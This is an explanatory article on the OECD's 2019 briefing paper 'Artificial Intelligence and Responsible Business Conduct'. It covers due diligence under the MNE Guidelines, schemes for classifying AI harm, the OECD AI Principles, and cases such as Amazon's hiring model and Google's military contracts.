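# The OECD's 2019 paper "Artificial Intelligence and Responsible Business Conduct"

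## The OECD's standards for companies and the origin of the paper

"Artificial Intelligence and Responsible Business Conduct" is a short briefing paper published in 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries. It explains how the OECD's existing recommendations to multinational companies apply to the harm that artificial intelligence can do. The OECD took the same approach, at much greater length, in its February 2026 guidance for AI companies.

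### The MNE Guidelines

Responsible business conduct (RBC) is the OECD's term for the expectation that companies contribute to development and address the harm linked to their business. Governments define this expectation in the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises (the MNE Guidelines), which they first adopted in 1976 and last updated in 2023. The 2011 edition was in force when the 2019 paper appeared. Governments, rather than companies, sign the Guidelines, and some of them are from outside the OECD. The OECD (2011) announced the 2011 edition as a commitment by 42 countries, and the OECD (2020) counted 49 in its annual report for 2019.

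The recommendations address multinational companies of every size and sector, private or state-owned, that operate in or from one of those countries. They do not bind the companies. Domestic law may cover the same subjects, and where the two conflict, a company should obey the law and follow the MNE Guidelines as far as the law allows. Each government, by contrast, must promote the MNE Guidelines and maintain a National Contact Point (NCP), an office that also handles complaints against companies. A decision of the OECD's Council obliges governments to give these offices enough money and staff.

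The 2011 edition has eleven chapters. Two set out general principles and policies, and the other nine each cover one subject: disclosure, human rights, employment and industrial relations, environment, bribery, consumer interests, science and technology, competition, and taxation. The human rights chapter was new that year and follows the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The employment chapter is based on the conventions of the International Labour Organization, and the consumer interests chapter covers fair marketing and reliable products.

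The chapter on science and technology, probably the first place a reader would look for guidance on AI, has little of use on the subject. The OECD's *Human rights due diligence through responsible AI* (2021) summarises it as encouraging companies to work with local universities, train local staff and license technology on reasonable terms. The chapter treats technology as a benefit to share with the host country and hardly addresses harm from the technology itself. The relevant chapters for AI were therefore those on human rights, employment and consumers, which apply whatever technology a company uses.

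### Due diligence and its six steps

Governments recommend in the MNE Guidelines that companies carry out due diligence, the continuing process by which a company finds, prevents, reduces and accounts for harm to people, society and the environment. The OECD (2018) explained how to do it in the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Business Conduct*, after two years of drafting with business, trade unions and civil society. (The guidance covers six of the nine subjects. Science and technology is one of the three it leaves out.) The steps are these:

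1. The company adopts policies on responsible conduct and builds them into its management and its dealings with suppliers and other partners.
2. It looks for harm, actual or possible, in its own operations, its supply chain and its other business relationships.
3. It stops the harm it is doing and makes plans to prevent or reduce the rest.
4. It checks whether those measures worked.
5. It tells the public, and the people affected, what it found and did.
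6. It provides remedy, or cooperates in providing it, where it caused or contributed to harm.

Strictly speaking, only steps 2 to 5 are due diligence, and the first and last steps support it. The order is flexible, so a company may work on several steps at once. It should repeat them when it launches a product or enters a new market.

The OECD calls the harm an "adverse impact" and uses "risk" to mean a potential adverse impact on other people or the environment. Companies normally use "risk" for threats to themselves, such as lost sales or a damaged reputation. A product that sells well and breaks no law can still be a high risk in the OECD's sense.

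Due diligence is also "risk-based," meaning that a company's effort should match the significance of the harm, which depends on likelihood and severity. Severity covers how grave the harm is (scale), how many people or how much of the environment it reaches (scope), and how far it can be undone. A company that cannot deal with everything at once should start with the most significant harm and work down. For human rights, severity counts for more than likelihood, so an improbable harm that nobody could reverse may come before a common one that a refund would settle. This ranking does not justify delay when the company itself is causing or contributing to harm, which the OECD says it should always stop doing.

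What else it should do depends on how it is involved.

| Involvement | Meaning | What the company should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | The company's own activities are enough to produce the harm. | Stop or prevent the activity, and provide remedy for harm already done. |
| Contribute | The company's activities produce the harm together with those of others, or substantially help or encourage someone else to do it. | Stop or prevent its own contribution, use leverage to reduce what remains, and provide or cooperate in remedy. |
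| Directly linked | A business partner does the harm, and that relationship ties it to the company's operations, products or services. | Use leverage to get the partner to prevent or reduce the harm. The duty to provide remedy stays with those who caused or contributed to it. |

In a hypothetical case, a lender uses scoring software that turns down applicants because of their ethnicity. The lender causes the discrimination. The developer has probably contributed to it if it sold the software without testing for bias, and a pension fund with a small stake in the developer is directly linked to it.

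Leverage is a company's ability to change the conduct of a business partner. It can come from contract terms, conditions that suppliers must meet to get business, or market power. A small customer of a very large supplier may have almost none, in which case the OECD advises it to pool its leverage with others through an industry association or to approach governments. Ending the relationship is a last resort, for instance after failed attempts to reduce a severe harm, and the company should first consider the damage that leaving would do.

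A company owes remedy if it has contributed to a harm, but not if it is only directly linked to it. The company is the first to judge which of these applies, an obvious weakness. If the people affected disagree, the OECD expects the company to cooperate in good faith with a body that can help settle the matter, such as an NCP.

### What a complaint to an NCP can achieve

The OECD calls a complaint a "specific instance". Trade unions, campaign groups and individuals can file one, usually with the NCP of the country where the problem arose. The NCP first assesses whether the complaint is material and substantiated, and whether pursuing it would further the purpose of the MNE Guidelines. If it accepts the case, it offers its "good offices", which generally means mediation, and either side may decline. It then closes the case with a public statement that reports any agreement. If there is no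 agreement, the NCP can make recommendations to the company, and some NCPs also state whether the company observed the MNE Guidelines. Some check later on what the company did. No NCP can fine a company, order it to pay compensation or force it to take part.

NCPs closed 30 cases in 2019, by the OECD's count. Seven went to mediation, and five of those ended in agreement. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, said in a statement annexed to the OECD's report that NCPs had rejected 15 of the 30 at the initial assessment. The most common ground was that the complaint would not further the purpose or effectiveness of the MNE Guidelines, a test that OECD Watch considers far too broad. The criticism received some official support in 2019, when other NCPs reviewed the British NCP and advised it to interpret the admission criteria broadly wherever possible, especially the "material and substantiated"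 criterion.

The share of companies that refused mediation was clearly higher than in 2018, and most of them cited parallel proceedings, according to the French edition of the report, the OECD's *Rapport annuel sur les Principes directeurs de l’OCDE* (2020). The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD complained that none of the union cases concluded in 2019 had resolved the workers' issues. In two of those cases, one against British American Tobacco and one against the mining companies BHP and Vale, the NCP had accepted the complaint but the companies would not take part.

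Companies that do take part may make real concessions. After campaign groups complained about its climate policy, the Dutch bank ING agreed to publish its direct and indirect emissions and to cut them to a level that fits the Paris Agreement. OECD Watch also welcomed an agreement about digital platforms' responsibility for the content they host, so the procedure had already been used in the technology industry. But NCPs received only 30 new complaints in 2019, down from 52 the year before, and 34 of the 49 offices received none. The OECD conceded that many NCPs lacked resources and that complainants were choosing among them, so that a few offices got a large part of the work.

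This remains the only formal way for someone harmed by a company's AI system to hold the company to the MNE Guidelines themselves. It works best with companies that are willing to talk.

### How the 2019 paper came about

By 2018 the OECD had written due diligence guidance for minerals, agriculture, and garments and footwear, and good-practice papers for the extractive and financial industries. Technology companies had only the general guidance. The Centre for Responsible Business Conduct, which works on the MNE Guidelines within the OECD's secretariat, took up digitalisation in 2019 and planned a workshop on it for 4 November. The workshop agenda, the OECD's *Responsible business conduct & digitalisation* (2019), states that the 2018 guidance applied to every sector, but that how it worked in practice for companies in the digital transformation "may be further explored". According to the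 agenda, NCPs were also seeing more complaints about new technologies, but it gives no number.

The Centre produced three papers on digital subjects that year. It later grouped the topics on the OECD web page *Responsible business conduct & digitalisation* as "The ABC of digitalisation", for artificial intelligence, blockchain and (online) content providers. Unlike the other two, the blockchain paper deals with a technology that companies might use to carry out due diligence, by tracing goods through a supply chain, and discusses whether blockchain is the right tool for that.

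The third paper, the OECD's *Platform Companies & Responsible Business Conduct*, is much closer to the AI paper in purpose. It sorts the problems of online platforms by chapter of the MNE Guidelines. Under human rights, it covers the live-streamed attack on a mosque in Christchurch, Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, and the weak position of gig workers. It treats competition, taxation and consumer protection more briefly. A table at the end lists ways to reduce each challenge, along with an open question, such as how far to hold a company accountable for harmful content that its users share. The paper surveys problems but does not explain how to run a due diligence process.

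The platform paper is also the clearest source on who was behind this work. According to its closing note, the Centre prepared it with Article One Advisors, a consultancy on business and human rights, and with support from the Dutch government, to inform the November workshop. One footnote cites a court ruling consulted on 29 October 2019, so work on the paper was still under way less than a week before the workshop.

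There is less evidence about the origin of the AI paper. The OECD lists it among its 2019 publications with no individual author, and reports that issue papers on AI and on online platforms informed the workshop discussion. The AI paper therefore existed by 4 November and was finished, at a reasonable guess, in October 2019. Article One probably contributed to it too, since one of the firm's founders moderated the AI session. The Centre likely wrote it specially for the workshop, as it did the platform paper, but this is not established.

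The workshop's organisers wanted to teach officials of the adhering governments about the new technologies and to help those governments' committee, the Working Party on Responsible Business Conduct, choose areas for future work. The AI session was an hour and a half long. The OECD's agenda lists four risks for it: discrimination, privacy, the effect of automation on job security, and use by authoritarian regimes.

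Martijn Scheltema, a professor at Erasmus University, was to introduce AI and its relevance to responsible conduct. Anna Bacciarelli of Amnesty International was to speak about discrimination in algorithmic decisions and the Toronto Declaration, a civil society statement on equality in machine learning. Cornelia Kutterer, who headed Microsoft's government affairs work in the EU, was to describe how the company developed its ethical principles for AI. Dirk Pilat, a deputy director at the OECD, was to present the AI Principles in the OECD's *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence*, which governments had adopted in May 2019.

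The choice of speakers was a little lopsided. The session's only company case was a developer's account of its own principles, and none of the day's named speakers was a trade unionist, although job security was on the list of risks.

Delegates were to vote on priorities for future work in a live survey at the end of the session and report their ideas to the Working Party the next day. In 2020 the OECD published *Digitalisation and responsible business conduct*, a stocktaking of government and industry initiatives. In 2021 it adapted material from the AI paper for a chart of the human rights that AI can affect, which appeared in a chapter of its annual *Business and Finance Outlook*.

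## What the 2019 paper argues

In the 2019 paper, the OECD mainly argues that companies' existing duties cover the harm AI causes. An employer who rejects women because they are women is discriminating, whether a manager or a computer model makes the choice. Companies that develop, sell or use AI should therefore follow the same six due diligence steps for AI as for the rest of their business, without waiting for governments to write a new standard.

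This account of the paper is based on two parts that the OECD adapted for its 2021 chapter: a figure showing which human rights AI can affect and a table of ways to reduce the harm. The paper's central claim also appears in documents from around the same time. The OECD (2019) relied on it in the agenda for the November workshop, while accepting that digital technology lets companies cause or contribute to harm "in new ways". Kaufmann (2020), chair of the governments' Working Party on Responsible Business Conduct, took the same position in *The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises in the Age of Digitalisation*, acknowledging that the MNE Guidelines do not mention digitalisation but arguing that they touch on every area in which a company and society interact.

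The practical advantage of this argument is that people can complain to an NCP about an AI system now, and the rules do not go out of date when the technology changes. But a duty this general does little to help an engineer who wants to know what to look for, particularly if the harm arises in a new way. The OECD tries to be more specific in the figure and the table.

### The rights that AI can affect

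The figure sorts the effects of AI by the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. The 2021 chapter discusses five of these rights in detail: privacy, non-discrimination, fair trial, expression and association. The examples below come from that chapter, not from the 2019 paper.

| Harm to | Example | Chapter of the MNE Guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- |
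| Privacy (Article 12) | Police match faces on surveillance cameras with photographs from social media and driving licences. | IV, human rights |
| Non-discrimination (Article 2) | In a 2013 Harvard study, searches for names linked with Black Americans were 25% more likely to bring up a prompt to look for a criminal record. | IV, human rights |
| Fair trial (Articles 10 and 11) | Courts in parts of the United States use AI to help recommend sentences. | IV, human rights |
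| Expression (Article 19) | Google, YouTube and Facebook built automatic filters for extremist content without disclosing how they work. | IV, human rights |
| Association (Article 20) | Whole Foods, which Amazon owns, tracks and scores stores that it thinks may unionise. | IV, human rights, and V, employment |
| Other labour interests (Article 23) | Software counts keystrokes and reports to managers when someone working from home leaves the desk. | IV, human rights, and V, employment |
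| Consumers | A search engine shows people different results depending on their profiles, so they see different prices. | VIII, consumer interests |

In its paper on online platforms, the OECD puts privacy, discrimination, expression, association and the right to work under the human rights chapter. The other chapter matches are inferences from what the chapters cover: fair trial under human rights, the two labour entries also under employment, and pricing under consumer interests. The OECD mentions differential pricing only as a kind of discrimination, but it warns on its current web page, *Responsible business conduct and technology*, that platform algorithms can manipulate consumers, which is a consumer matter.

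The OECD concedes that the categories overlap. Facial recognition is the clearest case. According to a 2016 study the OECD cites, half of all American adults were already in police facial recognition databases. Police have since been accused of using the technology to identify political activists for arrest during protests. That affects expression and assembly as much as privacy, so a company that leaves facial recognition to its privacy lawyers will probably miss much of the harm.

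The right to a fair trial differs from the other rights because companies do not run courts, but a company can still make a trial unfair by supplying software that nobody outside the company can examine. According to the OECD, if the defence cannot access the source code, it cannot dispute the accuracy of the system's output, and it is then doubtful whether a court should admit that output as evidence. The supplier decides whether the defence's experts can inspect the product, and a supplier that refuses has, in the OECD's terms, arguably contributed to the harm.

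A list like this one gives a company a starting point, but the OECD decided not to set a fixed list of harms in its 2026 guidance. Trade unions objected through TUAC, their advisory committee to the OECD, in a statement titled *Risk-agnostic approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*.

### Four types of harm

The paper's table instead sorts harm by how it comes about. The adapted version in the 2021 chapter has four types.

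| Type | Example | What the OECD suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm by design | A deepfake video that someone makes to damage a person's reputation and privacy | Company policies against developing such technology; investment in detection |
| Side effects | Biased police data that leads to discrimination | Work with civil rights groups during development and launch; a transparent way to complain; public oversight |
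| Side effects | A social media algorithm that promotes hate speech or false information | Moderation policies that also protect free expression; notice to users whose posts the platform blocks, and a way to object; public reports on removals |
| Failure rates | Biased inputs that lead to biased hiring | A balanced dataset; better validation and verification; work with civil rights groups |
| Intentional misuse | AI-powered surveillance | Limits on sales and product support to certain governments; public oversight of how they use it |

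The OECD gives examples of harm by design, side effects, failure rates and misuse, but does not define these terms. On the most natural reading, harm by design is harm the developer intends. A side effect is harm that occurs while the system does its job. For example, an algorithm that picks whatever holds people's attention will promote hate speech if hate speech does so. Failure rates concern the system's errors. Misuse is harm the user intends but the developer does not.

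Sorting harm this way is useful because it shows where to intervene. More accurate facial recognition does not protect a dissident whose government is looking for them, and may put them in more danger. Limiting sales might help, and it is realistic, since IBM, Amazon and Microsoft restricted or suspended sales of their facial recognition products in 2020, after the Black Lives Matter protests.

Some of the advice is weak. A policy against building harmful deepfake tools will not deter a developer who set out to build one. That leaves detection, which is mostly work for other companies. The surveillance example is also debatable. A government that buys a tracking system and uses it to track its opponents is using the product for what it does, so calling this "misuse" seems generous to a seller who knew who the customer was.

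The four types also don't determine which company has to act. That depends on whether the company caused the harm, contributed to it or is only directly linked to it, regardless of what it intended. A vendor that sells surveillance software without looking into the buyer's record may well have contributed to the abuse that follows. A company therefore has to work out both which type applies and how it is connected to the harm, and the table helps only with the type.

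### Amazon's hiring model

Amazon's attempt to automate part of its recruitment is a good test of the advice. The case comes from the 2021 chapter, since the table refers only to biased hiring in general. To vet job applicants, Amazon trained computer models on successful applications from a ten-year period, most of which came from men. Although nobody had programmed the models to prefer men, they learned to mark candidates down for the word "women" in phrases such as "women's college" or "women's basketball team". The experiment failed.

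Going by the table's own example, this is harm from failure rates. The OECD would have Amazon start with a balanced dataset. If the data had included as many successful women as men, the models would have been less likely to count the word against anyone. But if managers had held women to a higher standard for ten years, the balanced data would still reflect that standard. Deleting the word would not be enough either, because other details in an application can indicate a person's sex. The OECD calls these details proxies, and they are among its main concerns about discrimination.

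Validation looks more promising. A developer could run the same application through the model twice, with "women's basketball team" in one copy and "basketball team" in the other, and compare the scores. Involving civil rights groups during development, the table's last suggestion, makes someone more likely to think of such a check before launch.

The table includes no way for job applicants, such as women rejected by a model, to complain, though it includes one for biased police data and one for social media. The general due diligence framework partly fills this gap. Amazon built the model for its own use, so it would have caused any resulting discrimination and would owe remedy to anyone who lost a job because of it. The OECD's account describes the project as an experiment and does not make clear whether anyone lost a job this way. If nobody did, the harm was only potential, and dropping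 the model was the right response.

### Why the types are hard to apply

What happened at Amazon looks much more like a side effect than a "failure". The models were supposed to find people like those who had succeeded before, and they did. Such a model could have a very low error rate when scored against the company's past decisions and still discriminate.

The OECD does use that type for biased police data, and it is hard to explain why it treats the hiring example differently. In both cases, a model learns from data on people's biased decisions and repeats the bias. Yet the police example leads to complaints procedures and public oversight, and the hiring example to better data and more testing, when both need all four.

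The distinction has some merit. An employer controls its own recruitment data and can at least partly correct it. The developer of a policing tool usually has to use police records as they are, and no full record of crime exists to check them against, so some bias may be inherent in the product. Police are also a public authority, which makes public oversight the natural remedy. But this reasoning makes the distinction depend on who controls the data, which a company could not work out from the labels.

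A more recent scheme, from Hoffmann (2025), avoids the problem. For *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hoffmann closely studied over 200 real cases from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of more than 1,200 incidents. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms of harm from these cases, then tested the scheme on a random sample of 200. Three mechanisms are intentional (harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems) and three are unintentional (AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm").

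Hoffmann defines AI failures broadly enough to include biased output, so the category covers bias in both justice and recruitment. COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white ones. LinkedIn's search algorithm at one point apparently favoured men's profiles over women's. AI failures were the most common mechanism, accounting for 89 of the 200 sampled incidents.

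To remedy failures, Hoffmann recommends a complaints procedure, run by the organisation that uses the system, in which a person reviews the decision. The OECD's advice on hiring does not include this remedy. The evidence for it is fairly strong. In Arkansas, an algorithm that set hours of home care for disabled people miscalculated the hours for more than 19% of recipients. Many of them complained, but neither the state agency nor the software vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code.

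Integration harm is similar to what the OECD calls side effects. It arises when a working system is used in the wrong setting, or in one its designers did not consider enough. For example, Starbucks used software to match staff shifts to the expected number of customers. The software saved money but left employees with constantly changing schedules and unpredictable pay.

The four types don't cover the other two mechanisms. Leaving out attacks has mattered less so far, because most of the attacks in the database were experiments that hurt nobody. In one experiment, researchers got ChatGPT to reveal personal details from its training data, including phone numbers and home addresses. Most of the real attacks were attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards, often to misuse it.

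Failures of human oversight are the more serious gap, since many companies rely on a human check as their main safeguard. Hoffmann describes how the testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to catch people who sat an English test on behalf of visa applicants in Britain. Two staff members had to agree before ETS invalidated a flagged result. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings, so it should have been obvious that something was wrong with it. The reviewers still declared more than half of those tests invalid, and the British government cancelled visas and began deportations. Better data might have improved the software, but nothing in the OECD's table would have prompted anyone to check the reviewers. Reviewing their decisions in bulk would have exposed the problem.

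CSET's scheme also has problems. In 48 of the 200 sampled incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had built a system to do harm or misused an ordinary one. The OECD's deepfake example is ambiguous in the same way, because people can make such a video with a general-purpose tool. The database relies on news reports, so it over-represents dramatic incidents. It did not exist until November 2020, a year after the OECD's paper.

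Gradual harm is hard to fit into either scheme. Hoffmann leaves out AI's energy use, for instance, because it does not show up as a separate incident. The OECD's figure cannot easily include it either, because the Universal Declaration has no article on the environment, although the MNE Guidelines have a chapter on it.

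## The OECD AI Principles and their link to due diligence

Governments adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* on 22 May 2019, about five months before the Centre for Responsible Business Conduct finished its paper. The Recommendation was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and people usually call its five principles the OECD AI Principles. It is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment. It mentions the environment mainly as something that AI should help to protect.

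### What the Recommendation contains

A different part of the OECD, the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, developed the AI Principles. In May 2018 it decided to form an expert group, with more than 50 members from government, industry, trade unions, civil society, universities and the technical community. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the results into a draft, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the text in March 2019. In June the G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from that text, which gave them some standing in large countries outside the OECD, such as China and India.

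In plain words, the five principles are:

1. AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequality or protecting nature.
2. Those who build or run AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and keep safeguards such as the ability of a human to decide.
3. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system. They should be able to understand its result and, if it harms them, challenge it.
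4. AI systems should be secure and safe throughout their lives, even under foreseeable misuse, and those responsible should keep records and manage the risks continuously.
5. Those who build or run AI should be accountable for its proper functioning and for respecting the other principles.

The Recommendation also advises governments to invest in AI research, support shared data and infrastructure, allow experiments, review their regulations, prepare workers for change, and cooperate internationally. None of this advice is about getting companies to carry out due diligence.

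The Recommendation's link to responsible business conduct is in its introductory material. The preamble lists the MNE Guidelines first among relevant OECD instruments, and a background note presents the Recommendation as "complementing" existing standards on privacy, digital security and responsible business conduct. Governments also agreed in the preamble that such frameworks "already have relevance to AI", which is the central claim of the 2019 paper. But they added that some frameworks might need assessment and that new approaches might be necessary. The principles do not mention the MNE Guidelines, responsible business conduct or due diligence.

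### How it differs from the 2019 paper

The Centre's paper is about companies, while the Recommendation addresses governments and all "AI actors", meaning organisations and individuals with an active role in the life of an AI system, including those that only operate it. A police force that uses facial recognition is an AI actor, although it is not a company. A pension fund that owns shares in the system's developer is probably not an AI actor, but the MNE Guidelines apply to it.

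The AI Principles also differ from due diligence in that they mostly describe qualities an AI system should have, whereas due diligence is a process inside a company. A bank can learn from the principles that its credit model should not discriminate and that a rejected customer should be able to find out why, but not which problem to tackle first or what to do if a supplier is at fault. The fourth principle comes closest to due diligence because it calls for "a systematic risk management approach" at every phase, but it does not rank harms by severity or cover remedy.

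Due diligence also reaches further along the value chain. The Recommendation covers an AI system from design and data through testing and deployment to monitoring. The MNE Guidelines apply to business relationships, which can include the one between a developer and the company that finances it. The OECD's 2021 chapter mentions a complaint to an NCP about a Swiss bank's relationship with a Chinese surveillance technology firm. The bank apparently neither built nor ran the system, so it is hard to say which AI Principle it could have broken, but under the MNE Guidelines this is a fairly ordinary complaint about a business partner.

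The third principle supports the right of someone harmed by an AI system to challenge the result, but the Recommendation names no office to hear the challenge. In practice, the person has to go to whoever runs the system or to a court. The MNE Guidelines offer the National Contact Point (NCP) procedure, which is weak but at least involves someone other than the company.

### What companies had already promised

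The stocktaking the OECD published in November 2020 focused on AI and social media platforms. The OECD found that governments were mostly writing AI strategies and were wary of regulation that might put their country at a disadvantage. About 40% of the strategies mentioned at least one of the main concerns of responsible business conduct, such as human rights, competition, consumer protection or the effect on jobs. Roughly 35% planned some action on the disclosure of AI systems.

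Most of the company policies in the review contained a broad commitment to human rights, but companies that committed to due diligence largely meant identifying and managing risks. They said much less about the last three of the OECD's six due diligence steps: checking whether their measures worked, reporting to the public and helping to provide remedy.

### Matching principles to steps

The OECD tried to join the two approaches in the 2021 chapter. It argued that a company carrying out due diligence is also helping to meet the AI Principles, because each step "tracks closely with the five principles". It matched the steps to the principles as follows.

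| AI Principle | Due diligence steps | What companies should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits to people and planet | 1 and 3 | Build responsible conduct into policies and management, so that it shapes the product's design, sale and use. |
| Human-centred values and fairness | 2 and 3 | Identify harm and reduce it, with safeguards such as whistleblower channels, kill switches, human intervention and limits on sales. |
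| Transparency and explainability | 5 | Report publicly and regularly on due diligence, including progress. |
| Robustness, security and safety | 2 and 3 | Address harm in development, sale and use. This also applies to investors and to companies outside the technology industry. |
| Accountability | 6 | Provide remedy, or cooperate in providing it, where appropriate. |

The transparency principle matches Step 5 poorly. The principle is largely about people understanding or challenging decisions that affect them, whereas Step 5 is about a company describing its own due diligence. An employer could publish an excellent annual report on how it tests its hiring software for bias, and a rejected applicant could read it without learning why the software rejected them. An employer could also explain every rejection without publishing anything about its due diligence.

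The Santa Clara Principles, a code for social media companies, illustrate this well, although the OECD's chapter uses them for another purpose. Under the code, a platform should publish the number of posts it removes, notify the users concerned and let them appeal. Publishing the numbers fits Step 5, while notice and appeal are much closer to the transparency principle. Twelve of the biggest platforms endorsed the code in 2020, but according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, only Reddit fully implemented it.

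The transparency principle would fit better under Step 3, since a developer has to build explanations into the system, and Step 6, since a successful challenge should lead to remedy. The OECD more or less does this later in the chapter, where it quotes the principle in its advice on design.

The table omits Step 4, checking whether the measures worked. The OECD mentions "tracking progress" under Step 5, but only as something to report. Step 4 would fit naturally beside the robustness principle, which calls for continual assessment. The omission is unfortunate because companies were already neglecting this step.

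The first principle does not fit very well either. Due diligence aims to avoid harm, so a company can do it thoroughly for a product that benefits nobody. The other matches are reasonable, but following the six steps is not enough to satisfy the AI Principles.

### Questions for developers, vendors and users

The chapter is more useful where it presents due diligence as a series of questions. The OECD concedes that the division of responsibility between those who develop, sell and use AI is "still an open question", but expects each of them to start by mapping its business relationships and assessing how its product could do harm. A business relationship can begin before anyone signs a contract. The questions below are shortened.

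| Role | Questions |
| --- | --- |
| Developer | Who will probably use the product, and for what? Is it secure and safe, and could someone misuse it? Could it affect vulnerable groups especially? Are there suitable safeguards? Can the developer explain the decisions made along the way? |
| Vendor | Did the developer follow standards of responsible conduct? Is the buyer the end user or a distributor? Does the product come with a user agreement or training on its limits? |
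| Vendor selling to a government | Do the country's laws prevent abuse or allow it? Must data stay in the country, and does that threaten privacy? Is the government in a conflict, or abusing protected groups? If someone else will use the product, does the government control them? Can the vendor revoke the licence or disable the product? Does it have a harmful second use? |
| End user | Did the product come with guidance or training on its limits? Has anyone altered it during resale in a way that adds risk? |

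The questions about governments are the best of these because they are specific enough that an honest answer could stop a sale. The OECD identifies armed forces and private military companies as higher-risk customers, because the possible harm is large and the vendor may have little leverage. It also recommends that vendors read credible reports on a buyer's human rights record.

End users get only two questions, both about the product's state when they received it, but much of the harm comes from what they then do with it. ETS, the testing organisation that relied on voice recognition to detect cheating, could have answered both questions satisfactorily and still had reviewers who approved the software's mistakes. End users should at least ask who checks the output and whether those reviewers ever overrule it.

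The OECD then lists measures for three stages. During design, developers should make results easy to interpret, test for bias, and set up channels for employees and outsiders to report misuse. In the contract, the seller can limit who may use the product and for what, and reserve the right to end access or withhold updates and training. After the sale, the seller can monitor use, send alerts about misuse, switch off features or cut back support.

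The OECD considers technology companies' leverage over customers after a sale "very strong", since the companies keep updating and supporting what they have sold. This is true of a service that runs on the vendor's own servers, but much less so if the customer runs its own copy of a model or will not let the vendor see how it uses the model. Monitoring customers can also intrude on their privacy.

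### Google and Project Maven

The first due diligence step is a company policy. The OECD's main example is Google's response to Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense to analyse drone video with AI. In 2018 more than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build warfare technology. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would leave the project when the contract expired.

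Google then published its own AI principles, which listed four kinds of technology it would not pursue: those likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights. The OECD praised Google for listening to its stakeholders and predicted that the policy would "provide greater accountability to future undertakings". It also pointed out that the MNE Guidelines do not necessarily require a company to leave the defence sector, and that a company may stay if it does more due diligence.

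The stakeholders in the OECD's account were Google's employees. People living where the drones flew had at least as much at stake, but the account gives no indication that anyone consulted them.

The prediction has held up poorly. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika referred to global competition for AI leadership when they announced the new principles. Google's *Our AI Principles* now has three headings (bold innovation, responsible development, and collaborative progress) and no list of excluded uses. Google instead promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with "user goals", social responsibility, and principles of international law and human rights.

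Google's wording is therefore closer to the OECD's than it was in 2018, but its commitment is weaker. NYU Stern's *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That is a little harsh, because Google would have to do a lot to carry out due diligence in the OECD's sense. But Google does not promise in its principles to report on due diligence or provide remedy. The principles also put the user's goals alongside the rights of people the user might harm, and these can conflict when the user is an army.

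On 1 May 2026 the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, named Google among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese article about a BBC investigation, reports that Google's contract allows any lawful government purpose but rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Google told the BBC that it reviews such contracts against its AI principles.

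Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, in October 2026 in protest at its military contracts. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who had left earlier that month, told the BBC that Google apparently could not veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and seemed to know little about them. If Kirsch is right, Google has some of the contract limits that the OECD recommends but very little of the leverage it expects companies to have after a sale. The OECD would want to know how Google can find and stop harm on a network it cannot see, but would not object to the contract simply because the customer is an army.

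### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

Governments brought the two texts closer together in two steps. On 8 June 2023 they released an update of the MNE Guidelines. They had ruled out fully redrafting any chapter, but the science and technology chapter, now called "Science, Technology and Innovation", still changed the most, according to the OECD's *Recoding our understanding of responsible business conduct* (2023). In the new text, the OECD (2023) recommends that companies "carry out risk-based due diligence" on harm related to science, technology or innovation, and applies the chapter to the development, financing, sale, licensing, trade and use of technology.

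This is a change from the 2018 due diligence guidance, which left out science and technology. It also makes explicit much of what the 2019 paper had to infer from other chapters. The official commentary adds that due diligence should take account of "reasonably foreseeable improper use or misuse". This makes it harder for a company that sells surveillance software to a repressive government to treat the resulting abuse as solely the customer's responsibility.

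The chapter's recommendations do not mention AI, but its commentary says companies "are encouraged to consider" OECD standards on AI, including the Recommendation. That is mild language, even for a voluntary text. Companies face higher expectations, but *The 2023 Update of the OECD Guidelines Sets Stronger Standards for Companies* criticises the new procedures for mostly suggesting improvements to NCPs rather than requiring them.

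In the second step, on 3 May 2024, governments revised the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They moved risk management from the fourth principle to the fifth, accountability, and added that AI actors should "adopt responsible business conduct to address risks related to AI systems", including by cooperating, as appropriate, with suppliers and users. The risks now expressly include those to human rights, labour rights and intellectual property. The revision brought responsible business conduct from the preamble into the principles, but the preamble no longer names the MNE Guidelines and refers only to OECD standards on responsible business conduct.

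The new wording leaves out "due diligence" and does not define responsible business conduct, so readers have to know what the OECD means by it. It also applies to all AI actors, which oddly means that a police force should adopt responsible business conduct. The OECD presents its 2026 guidance as building on both texts, and that should help companies more than police forces.

The same revision slightly weakened the transparency principle. Under the 2019 version, AI actors were to give people harmed by an AI system plain information on the factors and logic behind the result, so that they could challenge it. Since 2024, AI actors should give this plain information "where feasible and useful". They should still provide information that makes a challenge possible, but the clause on challenges no longer requires that information to be plain or to explain the logic.

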